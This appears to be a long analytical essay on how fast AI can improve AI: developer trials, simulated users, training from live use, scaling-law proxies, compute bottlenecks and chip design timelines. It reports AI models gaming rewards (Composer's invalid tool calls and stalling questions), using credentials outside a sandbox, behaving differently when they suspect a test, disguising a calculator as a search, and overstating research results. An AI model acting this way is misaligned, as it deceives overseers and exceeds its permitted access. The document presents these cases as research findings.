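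A newer design avoids these refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight.

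| Trial | Comparison | Participants or task | Result (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | With and without AI | 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer with AI (2% to 39% longer) |
| From August 2025, returning developers | With and without AI | 10 developers | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| From August 2025, new developers | With and without AI | 47 developers | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
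| Pilot published in November 2026 | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | One eight-hour task | About 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 |

The last row can't extend the trend in the other rows, because it compares two AI models and has no group working without AI. It also covers only a single task, which can be scored by timing.

Other recent estimates are higher but less well founded. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but it warned there were reasons to doubt so large an effect. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and the maintainers' verdicts on AI-written code give some reason to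 doubt that.

AI very probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but nobody has measured the improvement well. Trials like these take months, and AI companies release new models in the meantime. Before the first trial ended, Anthropic had replaced the Claude models that most of the participating developers were using.

### Simulated users

A developer could avoid much of this waiting by simulating the people. In a typical set-up, one language model plays a customer, such as a shopper who wants to exchange a jacket for a larger size and has lost the receipt. It talks with a second model, the assistant under test, and a program then checks whether the shop's records show the right order. Thousands of these conversations can run at once, and the same set-up can serve as an RL environment.

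*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The comparison covered 451 people and 31 language models in the customer's role. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They all wrote in much the same style and seldom expressed frustration or left anything unclear, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave the assistants better reviews than people did.

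More capable models weren't necessarily better at imitating people. This matters for self-improvement because simulated users do not automatically become more realistic as AI advances. Companies train their models to be clear and helpful, which is poor preparation for playing a confused customer. A company with a popular product could instead train a model on its many records of how customers write.

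*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The simulated customers made assistants look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. An assistant's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer therefore can't correct the results by subtracting one fixed number, and would need real trials with different kinds of people and tasks.

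These errors matter more in training than in testing. An assistant that practises only with customers who give their order number straight away never learns to ask for it.

### Learning from live use

Developers can also train a model on its work with real users. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, does this with its own coding model, Composer. Cursor explained in March 2026 that it gives users the current version of the model and collects their responses, such as whether they keep the code or send a dissatisfied reply. It converts those responses into rewards and adjusts the model with reinforcement learning. The new version must then pass automatic tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to show that it has not become worse at anything important. If it passes, Cursor gives it to users and repeats the process.

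One cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests, code the improved model wrote stayed in users' projects 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had already used the method on a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. A cycle for that model took one and a half to two hours. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%.

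Cycles this short require plentiful feedback as well as quick feedback. If users keep half of a model's edits, a company needs about 30,000 edits from each of the old and new versions to detect a 2.3% relative rise in that share at the usual statistical thresholds. A service that makes a million edits a day would collect them in about an hour and a half.

A short cycle doesn't guarantee fast progress, though. If every five-hour update raised the share of edits that users keep by 2.3%, the share would double in less than a week, which is impossible if users already keep more than half. The gains from each update must shrink, as Ord expects for very short loops in general.

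Composer also learned to earn rewards without being useful. It acts through tool calls, which are commands to read files, edit them or run programs. Cursor originally left invalid tool calls out of the training data, and the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures. At another point, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It made far fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward.

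Live use exposes tricks like these sooner than a simulator would, because a user who wanted working code and got another question is likely to complain. But users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Code with a hidden security flaw may stay in a project for years, and until someone finds the flaw, the model is rewarded as if the code were good.

The method suits programming because people usually read a suggestion within minutes and then do something that shows whether it helped. Much skilled work provides no such signal. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute years later, and a firm that follows a model's advice on strategy never sees what would have happened otherwise. Even in programming, Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent, though clearer, as agents work for longer before returning to the user.

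Feedback in AI research can be quick or slow. AI companies employ many programmers who use new models before the public does, so they get feedback on everyday coding quickly. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy might delay a public release by some days without stopping researchers from using the model. But a suggestion about how to train the next large model may take months to check, unless a small training run can predict the result, and each large run tests only one combination of ideas.

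### When a model suspects a test

Developers want to know before release whether a model would delete important data or use passwords it has no permission to use, so they put it in an artificial situation where it could do so and watch what it does. A safety test of this kind is a simulation, and it predicts real behaviour only if the model would act the same way outside the test.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 stated this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that such awareness does not always appear in what the model writes, so counting mentions underestimates how often it occurs.

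The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show why this makes tests hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, it also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

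Mythos 5.2 may simply be much better behaved than Mythos 5, and Anthropic rated its risk of dangerous behaviour as low. A model that considers whether a situation might be a test is also not necessarily convinced that it is, and may act the same way regardless. Comparing its behaviour with and without suspicion is difficult because, at a suspicion rate of 96%, only about 40 of 1,000 test runs would show none. If the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could still be as high as 7%. Those 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as offering less temptation.

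More realistic tests would help, but more capable models are likely to be better at spotting unrealistic details. Test designers therefore have to keep improving their simulations just to keep them as informative as before. Robot simulators don't have this problem, because a robot's control program doesn't normally detect that it is in a simulation and change its behavior.

In December 2025, OpenAI described production evaluations, a way of building tests from real usage. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations that users have allowed it to use, removes identifying details, deletes the last response and has a new model write its own. Another AI model then checks the new responses for problems such as deception. The new models rarely treated these conversations as tests, at about the same rate as in ordinary use. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator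 while presenting the work as a search.

Recorded conversations have some of the same weaknesses as Waymo's replayed drives. They contain only what people have already asked, and every response before the last one came from an older model. An agent is harder to test this way than a chatbot, because its actions change files and websites, and someone has to simulate those changes. A laboratory that gives a new model a longer research project than any earlier model could manage has no recordings of such projects. It has to start by limiting the model's access and supervising it closely, and it can get its first evidence only as fast as the projects run.

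## Training runs: when small experiments stand in for large ones

AI research also involves long waits for test results, even though its experiments run entirely on computers. The models that matter are very large, and a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. The field test for a new training method is therefore a full-scale training run, which takes weeks or months and occupies chips that researchers could use for other experiments. Unlike road tests and drug trials, these runs are part of the loop by which AI improves AI, so delaying one directly delays the next generation of models.

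No company can afford a full-scale training run for every idea, so the speed of AI research depends partly on how well experiments on small models predict full-scale results.

### How a small run predicts a large one

In pretraining, a language model reads text and predicts each next word. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

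Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. Researchers call this curve a scaling law, and a common form is

loss = E + a × C^(−b).

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, a and b by fitting the curve to runs they have measured. To judge a change, they train a series of small models with it and another without it, fit a curve to each, and extend both curves to full size.

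This can work very well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. But a small error in a curve's slope causes a larger error in the prediction the further the curve is extended. In the made-up example below, each tenfold increase in computing cuts the part of the loss above E by 10% with the old method and by 9% with the new one. The new method starts with a 4% advantage.

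| Operations in the run | Loss above E, old method | Loss above E, new method | Computing the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10^20 | 0.900 | 0.874 | 1.9 times |
| 10^21 | 0.810 | 0.795 | 1.5 times |
| 10^22 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 1.2 times |
| 10^26 (full size) | 0.478 | 0.496 | 0.45 times |

A researcher who tested only the smallest size would expect the new method to need less than half as much computing as the old one to reach the same loss, but at full size it would need more than twice as much.

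By testing several sizes, the researcher can see the advantage shrink if the measurements are precise enough. Suppose the researcher uses the three smallest sizes and each measured loss is typically off by 0.2%. The predicted difference at full size is then off by about 1%, which is small enough to show that the new method will do worse. With measurement errors of 1%, the prediction is off by about 6%, and the researcher can't tell which method will do better.

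### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments can also make a good idea look useless. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms whose benefit is small or even negative in small models and grows with the size of the run. One example is mixture of experts, a design in which each word passes through only some parts of the network. To illustrate with invented numbers, it might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25.

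Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much such algorithms have mattered. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the team removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as computing grew, and the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounted for most of the gain at large scale. The benefits of many other innovations depended little on scale.

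So even if few ideas depend on scale, those few may account for most of the progress. Small experiments would then be reliable for routine improvements but least reliable for the few that matter most. It is harder to establish how often a promising change fails at full size, because companies seldom publish their failures.

In 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax described a case in which small experiments had misled it, while explaining the design of its M2 model. In full attention, a model compares each word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. MiniMax had replaced most of this in an earlier model with a method that needs less computation. Its small test models had scored as well on the standard benchmarks with that method as with full attention, so the change seemed harmless. But the large model was clearly worse at problems that need several linked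 steps of reasoning, and MiniMax returned to full attention for M2. The benchmarks had not measured this ability, and small models are probably too weak at such problems for the difference to show.

For about two years, an older mistake led companies throughout the field to train models that were too large for the amount of text they used. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to work out how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. They concluded that with ten times as much computing, the model should grow about 5.5-fold and the text only 1.8-fold. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally. Their model, Chinchilla, was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and read more than four times as much text, and it performed better with the same amount of computing. Later researchers traced much of the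 original error to effects that matter mainly in small models.

Scale-dependent gains also complicate forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which chips stay roughly fixed. Many of these forecasts depend on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

Each improvement in AI makes the next come faster when r is above about one, and progress slows when r is below that. If past efficiency gains appeared only because training runs kept growing, r would be lower once the runs stopped growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which "could very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion.

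Davidson later argued that the correction is probably small, because companies compare each new model with a recent one, and training runs don't grow much between the two. Suppose a company's 2026 model used 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it. The apparent gain is 3.3-fold. For a fairer comparison, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 size of 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

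These numbers are also invented, and Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress. Even this modest correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, so an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Whether that is a small change depends on how far above the threshold r started. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

### How long the real test takes

Leading companies rarely say how long their training runs last, but readers can estimate the length from published figures for the amount of computing used. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40% of full speed, would need about 29 days for 10^26 operations. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $140 million, and a run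 of 10^22 operations would cost about $14,000.

The table compares that estimate with stages for which developers have published figures. The two OpenRSI tasks come from a planned benchmark of AI research agents, and the times for them assume 256 chips.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest proxy | Record for training a small GPT-2-class model to a fixed loss | 1.4 minutes |
| Series of proxies | OpenRSI pretraining task, up to 2.5 billion parameters | 3 days |
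| Full pretraining | DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, on 2,048 chips | 54 days |
| Full pretraining | 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s | About 29 days |
| Later training | OpenRSI reinforcement-learning task on a 122-billion-parameter model | 3.4 days |
| Evaluation | Test of a model's ability to do AI research | Up to 8 days |

More chips shorten a run only up to a point, because each update to the model starts from the result of the previous one. Reinforcement learning adds a further delay, since the model has to finish a task before it can learn from the result. If an agent spends five hours on each practice task and training needs 200 successive rounds, the rounds take about six weeks. Developers can overlap some rounds, but the model then learns partly from attempts by outdated versions of itself. The delay will grow if companies train agents on longer tasks and the agents don't speed up to match.

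Evaluations take longer for the same reason. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the eight-day test, in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The 153 attempts could run side by side, but that couldn't shorten an eight-day attempt. Prime Intellect, which builds infrastructure for training AI, isn't confident that methods found this way would help in real training runs.

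Whether a training run takes minutes or weeks affects what AI can usefully automate. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the record in the table's first row from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, and AI systems contributed to some of the recent improvements. In a similar exercise by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that together cut training time by 11%. If each attempt took a month, trying 700 changes one after another would take 58 years.

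### Whether research labour can replace computing power

If AI supplied almost unlimited research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' past spending to try to find out which is more likely.

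In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

θ × A^φ × F^λ.

A is the quality of today's algorithms and θ a constant. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for the waste when many researchers work at once. F is the effective research effort, which combines research computing K with labour L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

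The weight γ sets the relative importance of computing. The most important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computing to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing. The company can easily replace one with the other when σ is high, but needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, when σ is zero.

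The next table shows what happens to research effort if labour increases and computing does not, with equal weights on the two.

| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 250,000-fold |

When σ is below one, the gains from adding effort have a ceiling, as in Amdahl's law. A software intelligence explosion would then require φ above one, meaning that ideas get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. When σ is above one, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed one, which they consider possible.

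Even with a ceiling, a large temporary acceleration is possible. If σ is 0.5 and computing has a weight of only 0.1, unlimited labour would raise effort tenfold before the shortage of chips stopped it rising.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. The companies responded by using so much more of it per employee that wages became a smaller share of their costs, as one would expect if computing can replace labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

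Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computing. An informative experiment has to grow as the largest models do, so they divided research computing by the computing needed for a full training run. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages fell as a share of costs, which suggests companies could not easily replace experiments with labour. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

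Data from the same companies and years therefore imply either that labour can easily replace computing or that it hardly can. More precise arithmetic wouldn't resolve this, because the two versions rest on different assumptions about whether researchers need chips or near-full-size experiments.

The data are also too weak to settle the question. The companies don't publish how much computing they spend on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of what they spent on training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Training computing then appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

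The first estimate is also shaky. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. None of the data come from a period when AI did much of the research, so they cover companies that hired more people rather than companies with a million digital researchers.

Better proxy experiments would matter in the second version. A researcher who can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of full size can do a thousand informative experiments with the compute for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu treat the size of this advantage as fixed. AI that learned to extrapolate from ever smaller runs would relieve the shortage even with σ near zero, but scale-dependent algorithms limit how small those runs can be.

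### How much AI already speeds up the work

The best recent evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

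METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica adds that its evaluators were confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. They thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Training runs are only part of a company's computing, though. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. Under this formula, a company would need 5.3 times as much labour to speed up software progress 2.5-fold with research computing held constant, but only 2.5 times as much if research computing also grew 2.5-fold. Allowing for growth in research computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration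 below half.

Total spending makes this plausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, though the figure doesn't separate spending on research from spending on serving customers. The distinction matters because a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without that growth in chips.

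*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same held-out computer code. From February 2026, loss fell about seven times as fast as it had since 2022. This is strong evidence that pretraining progress sped up, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI, human ideas or larger runs.

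Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Several 2026 models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, so large gains evidently don't require enormous training runs. This gives some support to Davidson's view that scale dependence is a limited problem. But the gains may have depended on growing numbers of chips for experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

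AI does much worse when it has to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI in which agents had to find a technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method.

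This was only one method, and researchers have many ideas that fail before they publish one that works. The result is compatible with METR's estimate. AI can make a laboratory much faster by writing code, fixing failed runs and tuning known methods while people supply most of the new ideas. Such a laboratory would speed up until it ran short of good ideas or chips to test them.

METR concluded that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also cautions that some bottlenecks are hard to recognise before they start to block progress.

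### Whether the gains compound

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models will become central to building their successors but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. The newsletter's *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction at each stage will use up the gains, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

Some of this friction comes from the work that AI can automate. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as loss, but a leading model has to improve on many measures at once, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of later training to gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially to doing so without making the model worse at something else.

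Adding agents also has diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher may manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects the final limits to be the best researchers' intuition and the time experiments take. People will also keep control of the largest budgets, since no company is likely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of chips unsupervised, but Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly.

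Losses prevent compounding only if they are large enough. Suppose one generation of AI adds ten points to a capability measure. If each later generation adds 20% more than the one before, progress accelerates despite the losses. If each adds ten points again, progress is linear. If each adds 20% less, the total gain stays below 50 points. Lambert's argument holds only if the losses cancel the amplification, and Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't measure their size. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a related caution that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

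The strongest evidence on the other side is METR's measurement that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast, because that figure already reflects any time Anthropic wastes on redundant agents, competition for chips and internal politics. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from it to estimate how much AI must be helping, but does not address Lambert directly.

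Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra gives them equal importance, as in the σ = 1 column above, so labour must increase by the square of that factor, or roughly four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that labour must increase about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

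On this account, even a steady doubling of the pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. That is a serious problem for the view that friction will soon use up the gains. But the tenfold figure depends on the assumed formula, and it would be much lower if research computing had also grown faster, as Tadepalli argues. Staff reports are weak confirmation, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

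A year of doubled progress could also mean either that AI sped up Anthropic's progress once, by automating most of the coding, or that AI is speeding it up continuously. If progress is still about twice the old rate in late 2027, Lambert's straight line will look right, though steeper than before. Progress at three or four times the old rate would be hard to reconcile with a straight line, unless Anthropic had bought enough extra chips to explain the difference.

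## Chips: the physical step inside AI's own loop

AI now helps design the chips used to train and run more capable AI, so chip development is part of the loop by which AI improves AI. Unlike a training run, chip development includes months of physical manufacturing and testing.

### From idea to working chip

Chip design, up to the finished layout, consists of thinking and computation. Architects first decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, and how data will move between them. Logic designers then write code that specifies what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers look for mistakes by running this code in a simulator and on an emulator, a machine whose reconfigurable circuits imitate the design much faster than the simulator can. Layout software places billions of transistors and routes the wires between them.

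Tape-out is when the company sends the finished design to the factory, and most of the work after that is physical. The factory makes masks, which are stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and uses them to build the chips layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. It then cuts up the wafer and packages the chips, and engineers test the first ones, known as first silicon. If these have a serious fault, the company changes the design and the factory makes new chips, which is called a respin.

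OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how long it takes to design and manufacture a chip. Jalapeño runs trained models rather than training new ones. Most of its dates come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The typical design time below comes from HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. The typical manufacturing time comes from the trade association ECIA, which says final assembly and testing can take another four to eight weeks.

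| Stage | Kind of work | Typical time | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, logic, verification, layout | Computation | 2–3 years | 9 months, by OpenAI's count |
| Fabrication and packaging | Physical | 3 to more than 6 months | About 6 months from tape-out in November 2025 |
| Testing first silicon | Physical tests and analysis | Several months | 3 months by late August 2026, and continuing |
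| Respin, if needed | Mostly physical | Another round of fabrication and testing | Revised version in the factory in August 2026 |
| Volume production | Physical | Builds up gradually | During 2027, mostly towards the end |

OpenAI (2026) announced that it had taken the chip "from design to production in nine months", but those nine months ended at tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. OpenAI plans to install the first chips in its data centres by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out.

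Most of the cost of developing a chip is also computational. The consultancy IBS estimated that designing a large chip for a 2-nanometre process, the newest generation of manufacturing, costs $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. These figures may well be too high. Semiconductor Engineering said that if an earlier IBS estimate of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip had been right, only two or three such chips would exist. Making the chips requires a factory, which IBS estimates costs about $28 billion, and better design software does little to reduce that cost.

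### Why chip simulators are unusually accurate

Chip designers have an advantage over roboticists and biologists because they only need to simulate parts that people engineered. Before a factory takes orders for a new process, it prints test wafers covered with transistors and wires of different sizes, measures them and fits equations to the results. Designers receive these equations and a library of small, ready-made circuits. They build most of the chip from this library and stay within the limits the factory measured, so the simulator rarely has to predict how an unfamiliar part will behave.

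Digital logic also stops small errors from building up. A wire may carry slightly too little voltage, but the next circuit still reads it as a 0 or a 1 and passes on a clean signal. If every signal arrives before the next tick of the clock, the chip does exactly what the code specifies.

For some circuits, engineers can prove that the circuit's output is correct for every possible input. Such proofs became much more attractive after 1994, when users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong. Random testing would probably have missed the fault because the errors were so rare.

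Simulators can predict both the speed and the correctness of a chip. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño matches measurements on the real chip to within 5%.

But more accurate simulations run more slowly. A one-gigahertz chip's clock ticks a billion times a second. A detailed simulation of a whole large chip might run at 100 ticks a second, so it would take nearly four months to simulate one second of operation. An emulator running at a million ticks a second would take 17 minutes, so a full day of emulation would cover less than a minute and a half of real operation. Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers use billions of hours of computing a year on verification. Each billion hours is equivalent to about 114,000 processors running nonstop for a year.

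Emulators also reproduce a chip's logic but not its heat or electricity supply. If thousands of arithmetic units start work at once, the voltage can dip and delay a signal past the next clock tick. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail even though each block is correct and the software starts properly in emulation, because some problems appear only when the parts interact under real conditions.

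### How often the first version is good enough

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 engineers and other specialists, 320 of them working on custom chips and the rest on reconfigurable chips. Only 5% of the custom-chip group reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough for production. The rate was 14.4% in 2024. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, it was 24% in the survey before that and had historically been around 30%.

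With 320 respondents, sampling error alone gives a range of about 3% to 8% for the true figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the latest fall. But many respondents work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens EDA also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. It sells verification software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

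In 2022, the leading causes of respins were logic errors, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of chips that come out working), according to SemiWiki. Logic errors remain a major cause in 2026, and Siemens EDA now also lists firmware, safety and security. Mistakes in firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, may appear only when the real hardware runs a real task.

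A chip that misses this standard can still be useful. The first version of Jalapeño was running large language models within three months of arriving in the laboratory, but OpenAI still ordered a revised version that does about 25% more work per watt. The survey therefore understates how well simulation predicts whether a chip will basically work. It is a better guide to how often companies manufacture a chip a second time, which is what matters for the length of the cycle.

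### AlphaChip and the dispute over its evidence

The best-known early attempt to automate part of this work is Google's AlphaChip. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used reinforcement learning to decide where a chip's large memory blocks should go, which is one stage of layout. The program placed the blocks one at a time and received a reward based on quick estimates of wire length and crowding. After training on other designs, it could produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. Google used the method for several generations of its own AI chips.

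Other researchers could not repeat the work directly, because Google had not released its chip designs or all of the code. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts. In 2023 they reported that an older search method and a commercial tool often did better than Google's method, and that the quick estimates used to calculate the reward poorly predicted the quality of the finished layout. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other designs and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated Google's paper and did not retract it.

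Google's use of the layouts in real chips is good evidence that the method works in practice. It doesn't show that a commercial tool given the same time would have done worse, which was the main point in dispute. Either way, placing memory blocks is a small part of a development cycle that lasts years.

### What AI has shortened by late 2026

AI agents now work on nearly every stage before tape-out. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, estimates that AI is cutting an 18-to-24-month design cycle to less than a year. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the strongest example because it exists as working silicon. AI helped explore designs and shorten verification, and it redesigned arithmetic circuits, making one kind of unit 8% smaller and another 10% smaller.

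AI's share of the time saved is unknown. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams, and Broadcom, an experienced chip company that turned the design into a manufacturable layout. Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending and a pragmatic design.

Start-ups have reported much faster projects, but on simpler chips and without the physical steps. Tom's Hardware reported that Verkor's agent turned a 219-word description into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours, but no factory had made the chip. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its system had designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects.

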